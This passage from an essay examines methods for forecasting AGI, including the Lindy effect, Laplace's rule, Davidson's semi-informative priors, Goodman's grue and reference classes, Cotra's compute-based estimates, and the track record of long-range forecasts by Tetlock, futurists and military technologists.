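The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland largely agree with Caves that the rule works best when we know only how long something has lasted. Monton and Kierland imagine an astronaut on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. Knowing nothing else, the astronaut should expect a geyser that has erupted for ten years to outlast one that has erupted for ten minutes. Caves allows the rule when we can't identify any time scale for something, but he thinks we usually can. Human institutions, for example, depend on people whose careers last a few decades.

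### The Lindy effect

The *Lindy effect* is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have more time left. Ord (2023) illustrates it in *The Lindy Effect* by asking which book will go out of print first, one that has been in print for three years or one that has been in print for three hundred. Most people would say the newer one. In one strict version of the effect, something that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting another t, as in Gott's rule.

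The effect holds if the *hazard rate* falls with age. This rate is the chance that something ends in the next short period, given that it has lasted so far. If the rate is constant and we know what it is, the effect disappears. For example, a radioactive atom that has survived for a thousand years is no more likely to survive tomorrow than a new one of the same kind.

Ord shows that the effect can occur without anything growing stronger, although the writer Nassim Taleb linked it to things that grow stronger under stress. Suppose that half of all new cafés have a 50% chance of closing each year and the other half have a 5% chance. In the first year, a café we know nothing about has a 27.5% chance of closing. After five years, nearly all the weak cafés have closed, and a surviving café has only about a 7% chance of closing in the next year. Our estimate falls because a survivor is probably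 one of the sturdy cafés, even though no café has become sturdier.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), a study of how quickly stored facts go out of date, found the effect in Wikipedia. It sorted content into six groups and measured how long it survived, and the hazard rate fell with age in all six. By its figures, content ten times as old is only about a fifth to a seventh as likely to change on a given day. The effect was strongest in the most volatile group, perhaps because whatever survives there has got past many editors.

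According to Ord, the effect can persist even if each thing becomes more fragile with age, provided we are unsure how fragile it was at first and the hazard rate doesn't rise too fast. The effect fails for adult humans, whose risk of death rises exponentially. It also fades eventually if we can be sure the hazard rate is above some minimum.

### Events that have never happened

We can also treat a run of years without some event as something that has lasted, and ask how long it will continue. If the event has never happened, we can't estimate its yearly chance by dividing the number of times it has happened by the number of years, because the result is zero, which would mean that the event was impossible. For AGI in 2021, the calculation was 0 divided by 65, counting from the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a research field. In 1902, the same calculation would have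 implied that aeroplanes were impossible.

Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. It adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a success and one without. After 65 years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/67. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, starts with this rule and finds it far too optimistic, because it implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. If we count months instead of years, the chance within ten years becomes 99%.

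Davidson kept the rule's structure but changed its starting point. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. This person knows that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so they should start with a chance of success much lower than a half. Davidson calls the result a *semi-informative prior*. A prior is the probability we assign before looking at more specific evidence.

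Let the chance of success in the first year be 1/N. In the simplest version of the model, the calculation goes like this:

1. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n).
2. The chance of failure in that year is therefore (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it fails, the chance of failure in the year after is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on.
3. To get the chance of k more failures in a row, we multiply these fractions. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + k − 1).

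Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. After 65 years of failure, the chance of no AGI in the next fifty years is 66/116, or 57%, so the chance of AGI is 43%. Gott's rule, applied to the 65-year wait, gives almost the same answer. With Davidson's preferred first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of no AGI is 364/414, or 88%, and the chance of AGI is 12%.

| First-year chance | Chance of AGI in the first 65 years, as judged in 1956 | Chance of AGI in the next fifty years, as judged in 2021 |
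|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 43% |
| 1 in 50 | 57% | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 23% |
| 1 in 300 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 4% |

Every row uses the same evidence, 65 years without AGI, so the gap between 43% and 12% comes entirely from what the forecaster assumed at the start. The evidence counts against the top row, whose assumption implied a 98% chance of AGI within those 65 years. If we start by giving the first and fourth rows equal weight, the evidence favours the fourth by about 54 to 1, and our combined forecast is about 13%. But it hardly helps us choose between starting assumptions of 1 in 300 and 1 in 1,000, because under both, AGI was unlikely to arrive in that time.

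For the same reason, a long record of failure is weaker evidence against AGI than it seems. To get the fifty-year chance below 2%, a sceptic would have to believe that the first-year chance in 1956 was less than about 1 in 2,400. That may be right, but the sceptic would need a reason for thinking so other than the 65 years of failure.

Davidson also counted effort instead of years. Research on AI was growing fast, so the next few years would add an unusually large amount of effort compared with the total so far. The estimated probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researchers' work, and 15% when counting the computing power used to build AI systems. His overall estimate, which allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

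### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised an objection that applies to every forecast based on past cases. He called something *grue* if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. The first emerald found after that date will be green if the green pattern continues, but blue if the grue pattern does.

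We can do the same with AI. Every year from 1956 to 2020 was a year without AGI. Each was also either a year before 2040 without AGI or a year after 2039 with it. Both patterns fit the record perfectly, but the first implies that AGI will never come, and the second implies that it will be here in 2040.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox shows that to learn from experience, we must first distinguish predicates we can project into the future from those we can't. Goodman's solution was to prefer predicates that people have often projected before, such as "green". Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, objects that establishing which predicates are entrenched in this way is no easier than establishing which classes matter in nature.

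A chemist might answer that emeralds are green because of traces of chromium or vanadium, an explanation that doesn't involve a date. Most of us would dismiss grue this way in practice. This doesn't solve Goodman's problem, because he could ask why we expect chromium to keep behaving as it has. But that doubt, like Hume's, applies equally to every forecast.

Davidson's method has a different defence, because it spreads probability over every possible date instead of projecting a single pattern. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, the chance that AGI arrives in exactly 2040 is about 1 in 400. Goodman's point still applies to the spread itself. The spread doesn't come from the data, so the forecaster has to defend it on other grounds.

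### Choosing a reference class

Davidson defends it by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do, which raises the *reference class problem*. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class we choose. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for defining probability as a frequency, but Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it affect the other main interpretations, including probability as degree of belief.

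Davidson used several reference classes and thought the most relevant was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. From these he derived a first-year chance of 1 in 50 on optimistic assumptions, or 1 in 300 after allowing for having listed only successes. Well-known mathematical conjectures gave about 1 in 170. Technologies that transformed work and society were rare enough to suggest less than 1 in 130. A first-year chance of 1 in 50 gives a 30% chance of AGI in the fifty years from 2021, and 1 in 300 gives 12%.

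A sceptic can object to the first class, because whether AGI is feasible is part of what we want to know. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the introduction, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, also objected that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and highly accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. Davidson had used a similar idea as a check, reasoning that if researchers are pursuing ten transformative technologies and we expect fewer than one success every twenty years, the first-year chance for each should be below about 1 in 100.

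*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem when we predict many cases at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check which ways of grouping them lead to accurate predictions. Nobody can do this for AGI, because its first arrival is a single event. The best available response is to try several reference classes and report the whole range of estimates, as Davidson did.

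### Russell's chicken

Suppose the farmer in Russell's example feeds his chicken on 99 mornings and wrings its neck on the hundredth. After the 99th feeding, the rule of succession gives a 100/101 chance, or about 99%, that he will feed it the next morning.

The chicken would do no better with Gott's rule. If every morning it expected to live for as many more days as it had already lived, its estimates would be too low during the first half of its life and too high during the second. Ord says such estimates are always well calibrated, meaning that they are too low about as often as too high, but he adds that this doesn't make them accurate. When the hazard rate rises steeply with age, they are usually far too low or far too high.

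The chicken treated each feeding as a sign of safety, but each one also made it fatter and brought its death nearer. People who cite decades without AGI as evidence that it is far off may be making the same mistake. Those decades also produced better methods and faster computers, but Davidson's model counts each year without AGI only as evidence against its arriving soon.

One reply is that the chicken should have looked at other chickens. If it had known how long the farmer usually kept them, it could have made a good forecast without understanding why he kept them. For AGI, the equivalent is to look at the technologies in Davidson's reference classes, but these differ from one another much more than chickens do.

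Davidson also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades, their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow that there may be only one. He tried only a few such models and acknowledged that others might differ more. Anyone who knows how many steps remain has better evidence than this method can use.

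### Knowledge, starting point or false precision

Such estimates are easiest to defend as knowledge when there are many similar cases. Gott's ranges were right for about 95% of the world's leaders, so we know something about how often his rule works for leaders. We don't learn much from that about any one leader, and we have no comparable record of forecasts to check for AGI.

The argument that the 12% is falsely precise concerns its inputs. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the report on the forum LessWrong, called the framework "useless" because there was no clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI that could have a sensible probability. Davidson set several inputs by intuition, and thought that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more about what each reference class implies. Changing the 1 in 300 by a factor of three in either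 direction gives anything from 5% to 23%, so the method does not justify quoting the 12% as if it were a measurement.

Davidson presented his figures as a starting point, to be revised in light of other evidence, and Ord likewise recommends the Lindy estimate when we have little information. This is the most defensible way to use these estimates. Even a rough starting point can be useful, since it keeps us from treating an event as impossible because it has never happened, or as imminent because people are excited about it.

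The weaker the other evidence is, the more a forecast depends on the assumption we started with. Suppose we learn something that is four times as likely if AGI will arrive within fifty years as if it won't. That would raise an estimate of 12% to 35%, and one of 43% to 75%, so the two forecasters would still disagree substantially. If it were a hundred times as likely, their estimates would rise to 93% and 99%, and we would hardly need to settle which starting assumption was right.

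## The track record of long-range forecasts

Forecasters can start from base rates, but to go further they usually rely on their own judgement or an expert's. People have made long-range forecasts for long enough that we can check how good that judgement has been. The best-known assessment is by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has been scoring predictions since the 1980s. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from a few lucky hits.

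Masrani quotes this in a footnote and takes it to mean that nobody can predict the long-term future of politics, economies or civilisation. Tetlock and Gardner made the weaker claim that nobody had shown such forecasts to work, which would also be true if nobody had checked.

### What Tetlock had measured by 2015

Hardly anybody had checked how long-range forecasts turned out. The main study behind the remark was Tetlock's own *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which 284 experts put probabilities on political and economic events, such as whether a governing party would keep its majority or a country's growth would speed up. The forecasts he called long-term usually looked three to five years ahead. He also asked for some forecasts ten and twenty-five years ahead, but when the book came out, only a few of the ten-year ones had come due and none of the twenty-five-year ones.

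Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, gives Tetlock's scores and remarks that accuracy fell less over those years than he had assumed. Here they are, converted into percentages:

| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 16% |
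| Experts, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 16 points | 13% |
| People from other fields, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 14% |
| People from other fields, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 14 points | 13% |

These scores are poor at either horizon. Experts did slightly worse at the longer one, and the accuracy of people forecasting outside their own field hardly changed. Many readers wrongly took Tetlock and Gardner's statement that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" to mean that it had nearly reached chance by then.

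Tetlock's later research, the Good Judgment Project, couldn't supply the missing evidence on long-range forecasts, because most of its questions closed within six months. A year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance. The superforecasters did much better, and they were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but we can't infer their accuracy ten years ahead from one year of data.

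Tetlock and Gardner were still right to complain about the lack of evidence. Governments and publishers pay for forecasts of the next twenty years, and forecasters ought to show that their methods work. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) excerpts an article by Tetlock and the political scientist Mike Horowitz about the US National Intelligence Council, which had been publishing forecasts 15 to 20 years ahead since 1997. The council correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, but we can learn little from a success like this without knowing how many similar predictions failed.

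Tetlock and Gardner also expected failure on theoretical grounds, because small disturbances grow in complex systems. This can't by itself explain a limit of ten years. Small errors ruin a weather forecast in about two weeks and a forecast of the Earth's position in about 100 million years, so we have to measure how fast such errors grow in politics.

### Twenty-five-year forecasts of bombs and borders

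The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1997 came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the 1997 forecasts together with a smaller set from 1988. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to conduct at least one nuclear test and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would break away.

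The forecasters had two simple rules to beat. One was to predict no change every time. The other was to give every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change actually occurred. Nobody could have followed the second rule at the time, because it uses knowledge of how many changes there would be. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
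|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Always give the true base rate | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did about twice as well as the base rate in 25-year forecasts. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within that time and 9% to those that didn't. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%, so they also distinguished the two groups, but less sharply. On borders, specialists had no advantage. They gave an average of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 14% to those that didn't.

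One specialist's notes from 1997 show how the successful forecasters reasoned. The specialist wrote that many states could build a bomb but strong forces deterred most of them, that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the following year, and North Korea held its first test in 2006, nine years after the forecast. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a short checklist might reproduce most such forecasts: whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, and whether allies could reassure it or opponents could force it to stop.

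This is the best evidence so far that people can forecast politics beyond the obvious more than ten years ahead, and it appeared after Masrani's essay, but it is limited. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and they account for all ten positive outcomes among the 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, because Tetlock asked about some of them in both years and at three horizons. Only 15 of the participants were nuclear specialists. They spent about a minute on each country, and the probability scale moved in steps of 10%, so they had to round a risk of 3% down to zero.

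Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters "a sporting chance". They left out hopeless questions, such as who would be US president in 25 years, and trivial ones, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb. The specialists beat the simple rules, even though easy cases, as Sweden and Brazil arguably were, help those rules too. They also beat the non-specialists when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the countries that did go nuclear.

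A more serious limit on applying the result to AGI is that none of these forecasts depended on an unknown discovery. Physicists had known how to build a nuclear weapon since 1945, and India had exploded one in 1974. The forecasters had to judge what governments would do with existing knowledge, a kind of prediction that Popper's argument doesn't address.

### Forecasts of new technology

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each predicted technology existed yet, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76.

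Kott and Perconti conclude that such forecasts are accurate enough to guide research spending, but their test was generous. They counted a technology as achieved if any advanced country had a tested prototype, even if no army used it. Where the original author had written that something was possible if research went well, they changed this to say that it would happen, which may have turned some cautious remarks into successes and others into failures. They left out predictions too vague to judge. They also did not count important technologies that all five sources had missed, and they call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study.

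They also had no figure for how well guessing would have scored, and their list shows why that is hard to calculate. One source predicted that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft, and another that no such guns would be available on the ground or in the air. At least one prediction had to be wrong, and one was very likely to be right, regardless of what anyone knew about electromagnetic guns.

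The differences between subjects are more informative than the average, because the same judges applied the same test to all of them. Predictions about sensors, communications, computing and electronic warfare scored 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65. In 2002 Richard Albright found a similar gap in *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. About 80% of its forecasts about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Albright thought this was because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had a trend to extrapolate. Kott and Perconti think the reasons are far from obvious. Another possible reason is that a working prototype of a sensor is easier to build than one of a tank.

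In 2013, by contrast, Fye and colleagues found that only 14% of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were successful, compared with nearly 40% of shorter ones. Much of the difference from Kott and Perconti's 0.76 comes from what counts as success. Fye and colleagues allowed the date to be off by at most 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have robot scouts in 2020, and the first ones appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success because the robots existed by 2020, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the robots came fifteen years early and 30% of 24 years is only about seven.

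Both tests are valid, but for different questions. The first is enough for an army deciding whether to prepare for robot scouts by 2020, but deciding when to buy them requires something like the second. "We will have AGI in the next 50 years" is a prediction of the first, easier kind, because it sets a deadline rather than a specific date.

### Novelists and futurists

Tyler Cowen has asked people who believe in forecasts of advanced AI how well past thinkers predicted the future, and told them not to pick thinkers who became famous for being right. Holden Karnofsky responded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky was then co-head of Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their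 fiction rather than for being right about the future.

Arb searched 475 files of the three authors' essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, and ignored their stories. These are the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead:

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
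| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, that a crewed expedition would be in planning, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

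Arb's scorers also rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. Of the most surprising predictions they could judge, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Karnofsky finds Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, and thinks the three did about as well as we would expect from thoughtful people who were not trying very hard. Researchers who forecast AI have put in much more work, so he expects them to do better. He argues that even if they do no better than Asimov, a forecast with an even chance of being right about something so important deserves attention.

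The last step is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether AI forecasters resemble Asimov or Heinlein. Karnofsky also admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good track record. Arb's difficulty ratings are meant to help, but the scorers made them decades later, when it is hard to remember how surprising a phone with a screen once was.

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He chose people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu couldn't calculate a rate for the others because their predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future, but most of the ones he could judge were wrong.

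For contrast, Luu looked at people he remembered as having been right, though he warns that this selection is biased. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50%, and early leaders of Microsoft had been strikingly right about which technologies would matter. Luu thinks they did well because they knew their field in detail and learned from their mistakes. The futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about.

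Kurzweil exaggerated the trend in life expectancy before he extrapolated it. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu points out that the actual gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that it was not speeding up. Luu found the same habit of rounding up in other futurists and in some longtermists.

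### Why the scores disagree

Karnofsky and Luu scored different people, so they could both be right. But scorers have also disagreed widely about Kurzweil alone:

| Scorer | Predictions | Right or roughly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions made since the 1990s | 86% |
| A 2013 project | Predictions from 1999 about 2009 | About half |
| A 2020 follow-up | Predictions from 1999 about 2019 | A little over a quarter |
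| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |

Some of the gap arises because each row covers different predictions. But Kurzweil's admirers cited the Wikipedia list as support for his 86% figure, and Luu found that almost none of the predictions on it were right.

Judges can disagree this much because many predictions are so vague that a lenient judge can count them as right and a strict one as wrong, even when both agree about what happened. Muehlhauser gives examples from 1964, including predictions that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use at some time between 1972 and 1988, and that a central data store with "wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. The second could describe the internet, but the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

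Even a precise prediction can be hard to check. In 1980 somebody predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources had no figures for that exact year, and people disagree about where a city ends. Measured accuracy can also depend heavily on the standard used. In Kott and Perconti's data, the average score was 0.76, but 81% of predictions were right if a score of at least a half is enough, and 89% were right if it is enough to have named a direction of research that still looks promising.

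A fixed rule removes some of this freedom but can give strange results. Muehlhauser paid for a study that applied the rule from Fye and colleagues' study to more than 400 old forecasts. One forecaster had said in 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a near miss. But under the rule, the forecast counted as a prediction of when the figure would first reach 55%. That happened in 1985, so the forecast was marked as a failure. Another forecast correctly described the antennas that NASA would have in 1985, but it failed because NASA already had them in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusion from the study.

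A high score may also mean only that the forecaster chose safe predictions. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for betting against other people's dramatic claims. Getting five out of ten right would be ordinary for coin tosses but remarkable for inventions that each had a 5% chance of appearing. To judge skill, we need to compare forecasters with a simple rule or with other people who answered the same questions, and few old forecasts allow this.

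Famous forecasters are not a fair sample either. Some became famous because a bold prediction came true, which makes forecasters in general look better than they are. But publishers and television producers also like bold predictions before anyone can check them, which favours people who will turn out to be wrong. The second bias probably affects Luu's list more, because the people on it are known for making predictions rather than for getting them right.

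Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. About 45% of the predictions in *The Year 2000* came true, and Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were 90–95% confident in them. If so, they were badly overconfident. Karnofsky answers that Kahn and Wiener could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. Both may be correct, because a forecaster who says "90%" and is right 45% of the time is overconfident, but we could still use their predictions if we knew to halve the stated probabilities.

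All this explains why Muehlhauser found so little usable evidence. He started collecting old forecasts so that he could score them himself, but soon decided that the results wouldn't be worth the effort. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies had gone back to check their forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy. The obvious remedy is to ask many people precise questions, record their probabilities, and compare different methods on the same questions, but testing ten-year forecasts this way takes ten years.

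### Which forecasts beat chance

Only two of these studies of forecasts more than ten years ahead allow a fair comparison with guessing. One is the study of bombs and borders, and the other, which Kott and Perconti describe, is about mental health care. In 1981 researchers listed 18 possible developments in that field and predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. Thirteen of the predictions were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill.

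Forecasters seem able to beat chance at 25 years when events are slow and their causes are already visible, as when a country has a weapons programme and a powerful enemy. They also beat chance on borders, probably because they knew where the disputes were. But specialising in borders didn't help them predict which disputes would escalate, and their errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons. The records for solar panels and computers suggest that technology forecasts do better when there is a steady trend to follow, though nobody has measured most technology forecasts against chance.

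Nobody has shown comparable skill on questions that depend on close contests or single decisions. Tetlock and Gardner say it is impossible to forecast who will win a US presidential election twelve years away. Muehlhauser doubts that anyone can predict better than chance which party will have a majority two elections from now. There is also no good evidence that anyone can predict the year a particular invention will appear more than ten years in advance.

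Some researchers hope to avoid the wait by identifying people who forecast well over short periods and trusting their longer-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues could try this with nuclear war, because the 1997 group had estimated its probability over periods of up to a hundred years. The proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. None were used, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups' hundred-year estimates were almost the same, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record made little difference to the forecast.

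The specialists' lead was also fragile. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have done worse than the others on that question, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a forecaster's record is hard to use for events this rare.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger attempt to connect short-range and long-range forecasts, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Specialists and superforecasters estimated near-term and long-term risks to humanity, then spent four months trying to persuade one another. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. The specialists remained more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run.

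In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts from its tournament that had come due, about three years after people made them. Specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. The more accurate forecasters did not differ noticeably from the less accurate ones in their views about long-run risks, so the check could not settle which group had the better estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

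## The forecast of AGI within fifty years

Masrani's example covers a much longer period than the three years after 2022 over which people underestimated AI. A forecast made in 2021 that "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" covers any time up to 2071. Five of those years have passed, so we can look at the evidence people had then and at what has happened since.

### What the forecast asserts

Whether the forecast comes true depends on what counts as AGI, and the people trying to build it define it differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general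 relativity (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

A system that can do whatever an ordinary office worker does at a computer, but can't cook, nurse or mend a roof, would be a Minimal AGI. It would fail the Einstein Test, as nearly all people would, and it might not meet OpenAI's definition, because much paid work is physical.

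Small changes in the wording of a question can shift forecasts of AGI by decades. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median researcher gave this an even chance by 2061. Others were asked about every occupation instead, and their median was 2138. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, yet the second date was 77 years later. AGI before 2071 was more likely than not according to the first answer, but unlikely according to the second.

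The forecast gives a deadline rather than a specific year, so a forecaster can have good grounds for it without knowing when AGI will arrive. If AGI had a steady 1.4% chance of arriving each year, the chance of it arriving within fifty years would be about 50%.

### What supported it in 2021

Before Grace and colleagues' survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one whose respondents gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050. Masrani probably took the dates his essay attributes to Bostrom from this survey. Forecasters on Metaculus also expected the first general AI system around the middle of the century. These forecasts agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since the people making them read one another's estimates.

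Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, offered an argument as well as a date. Daniel had said that longtermists could predict when a brain's worth of computing power would become affordable if Moore's law continued. In a draft report of September 2020, Cotra had already attempted something similar, but asked how much computing it would take to train a system with transformative effects on the world. Her reasoning went roughly like this:

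1. A human brain does the equivalent of perhaps 10^15 simple calculations a second. Over thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, that makes 10^24.
2. Training an AI system might take about as much computing as one brain does while growing up. At the other extreme, it might take as much as evolution needed to produce brains, which Cotra put at about 10^41 calculations.
3. The amount developers can afford grows as chips get cheaper, algorithms get more efficient and companies spend more.
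4. A forecaster can spread probability over the possible requirements and work out when each becomes affordable.

GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 calculations to train. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years until it reached about 1% of America's national income. Together these make the affordable amount grow tenfold about every 2.6 years, and more slowly once spending reaches its ceiling. Here is what a simplified version of the calculation gives:

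| Calculations needed to train the system | Year they become affordable |
|---|---|
| 10^24 (one brain growing up) | 2021 |
| 10^34 (well inside Cotra's range) | about 2047 |
| 10^41 (evolution) | early 2070s |

Cotra's full calculation gave an even chance by about 2050 and roughly 80% by 2100. Fifty years covered most of the range, so the forecast didn't depend on knowing which requirement was right.

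The forecast depends on the assumed rates of growth. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had been halving the computing power needed for language models about every eight months. Using this rate and changing nothing else moves the date in the middle row of the table from 2047 to about 2035. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that misestimating one parameter can ruin a project of this kind. Another commenter suspected that social pressure had pushed such estimates towards later dates, but admitted that this was hard to test.

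Developers may also be able to afford the computing without knowing how to build AGI with it. They passed 10^24 calculations long ago, and the first models beyond that level were not AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, called estimates based on biology a "trick that never works". One such estimate came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used a comparison with the brain and expected computers of human power by 2010.

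### What counted against it

Masrani objected that no law of nature makes technology advance. He mocked longtermists for believing in "The Law of Inevitable Technological Progress", under which GPT-3 is one step closer to superintelligence than GPT-2. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in April 2021, in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who had compared such reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

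In 2021 many researchers thought that language models would not lead to AGI, because the models wrote fluently but reasoned poorly. Deutsch had written in 2012 that perhaps only a single idea was missing for AGI, but that it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

Sceptics could also point to the record of past predictions. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters put its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in, and the experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts.

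A forecast of AGI within fifty years would also have been wrong if made in any year from 1956 to 1970. But these fifteen failures all follow from one fact, that nobody had built AGI by 2020, and Davidson's low starting estimates already reflect that fact.

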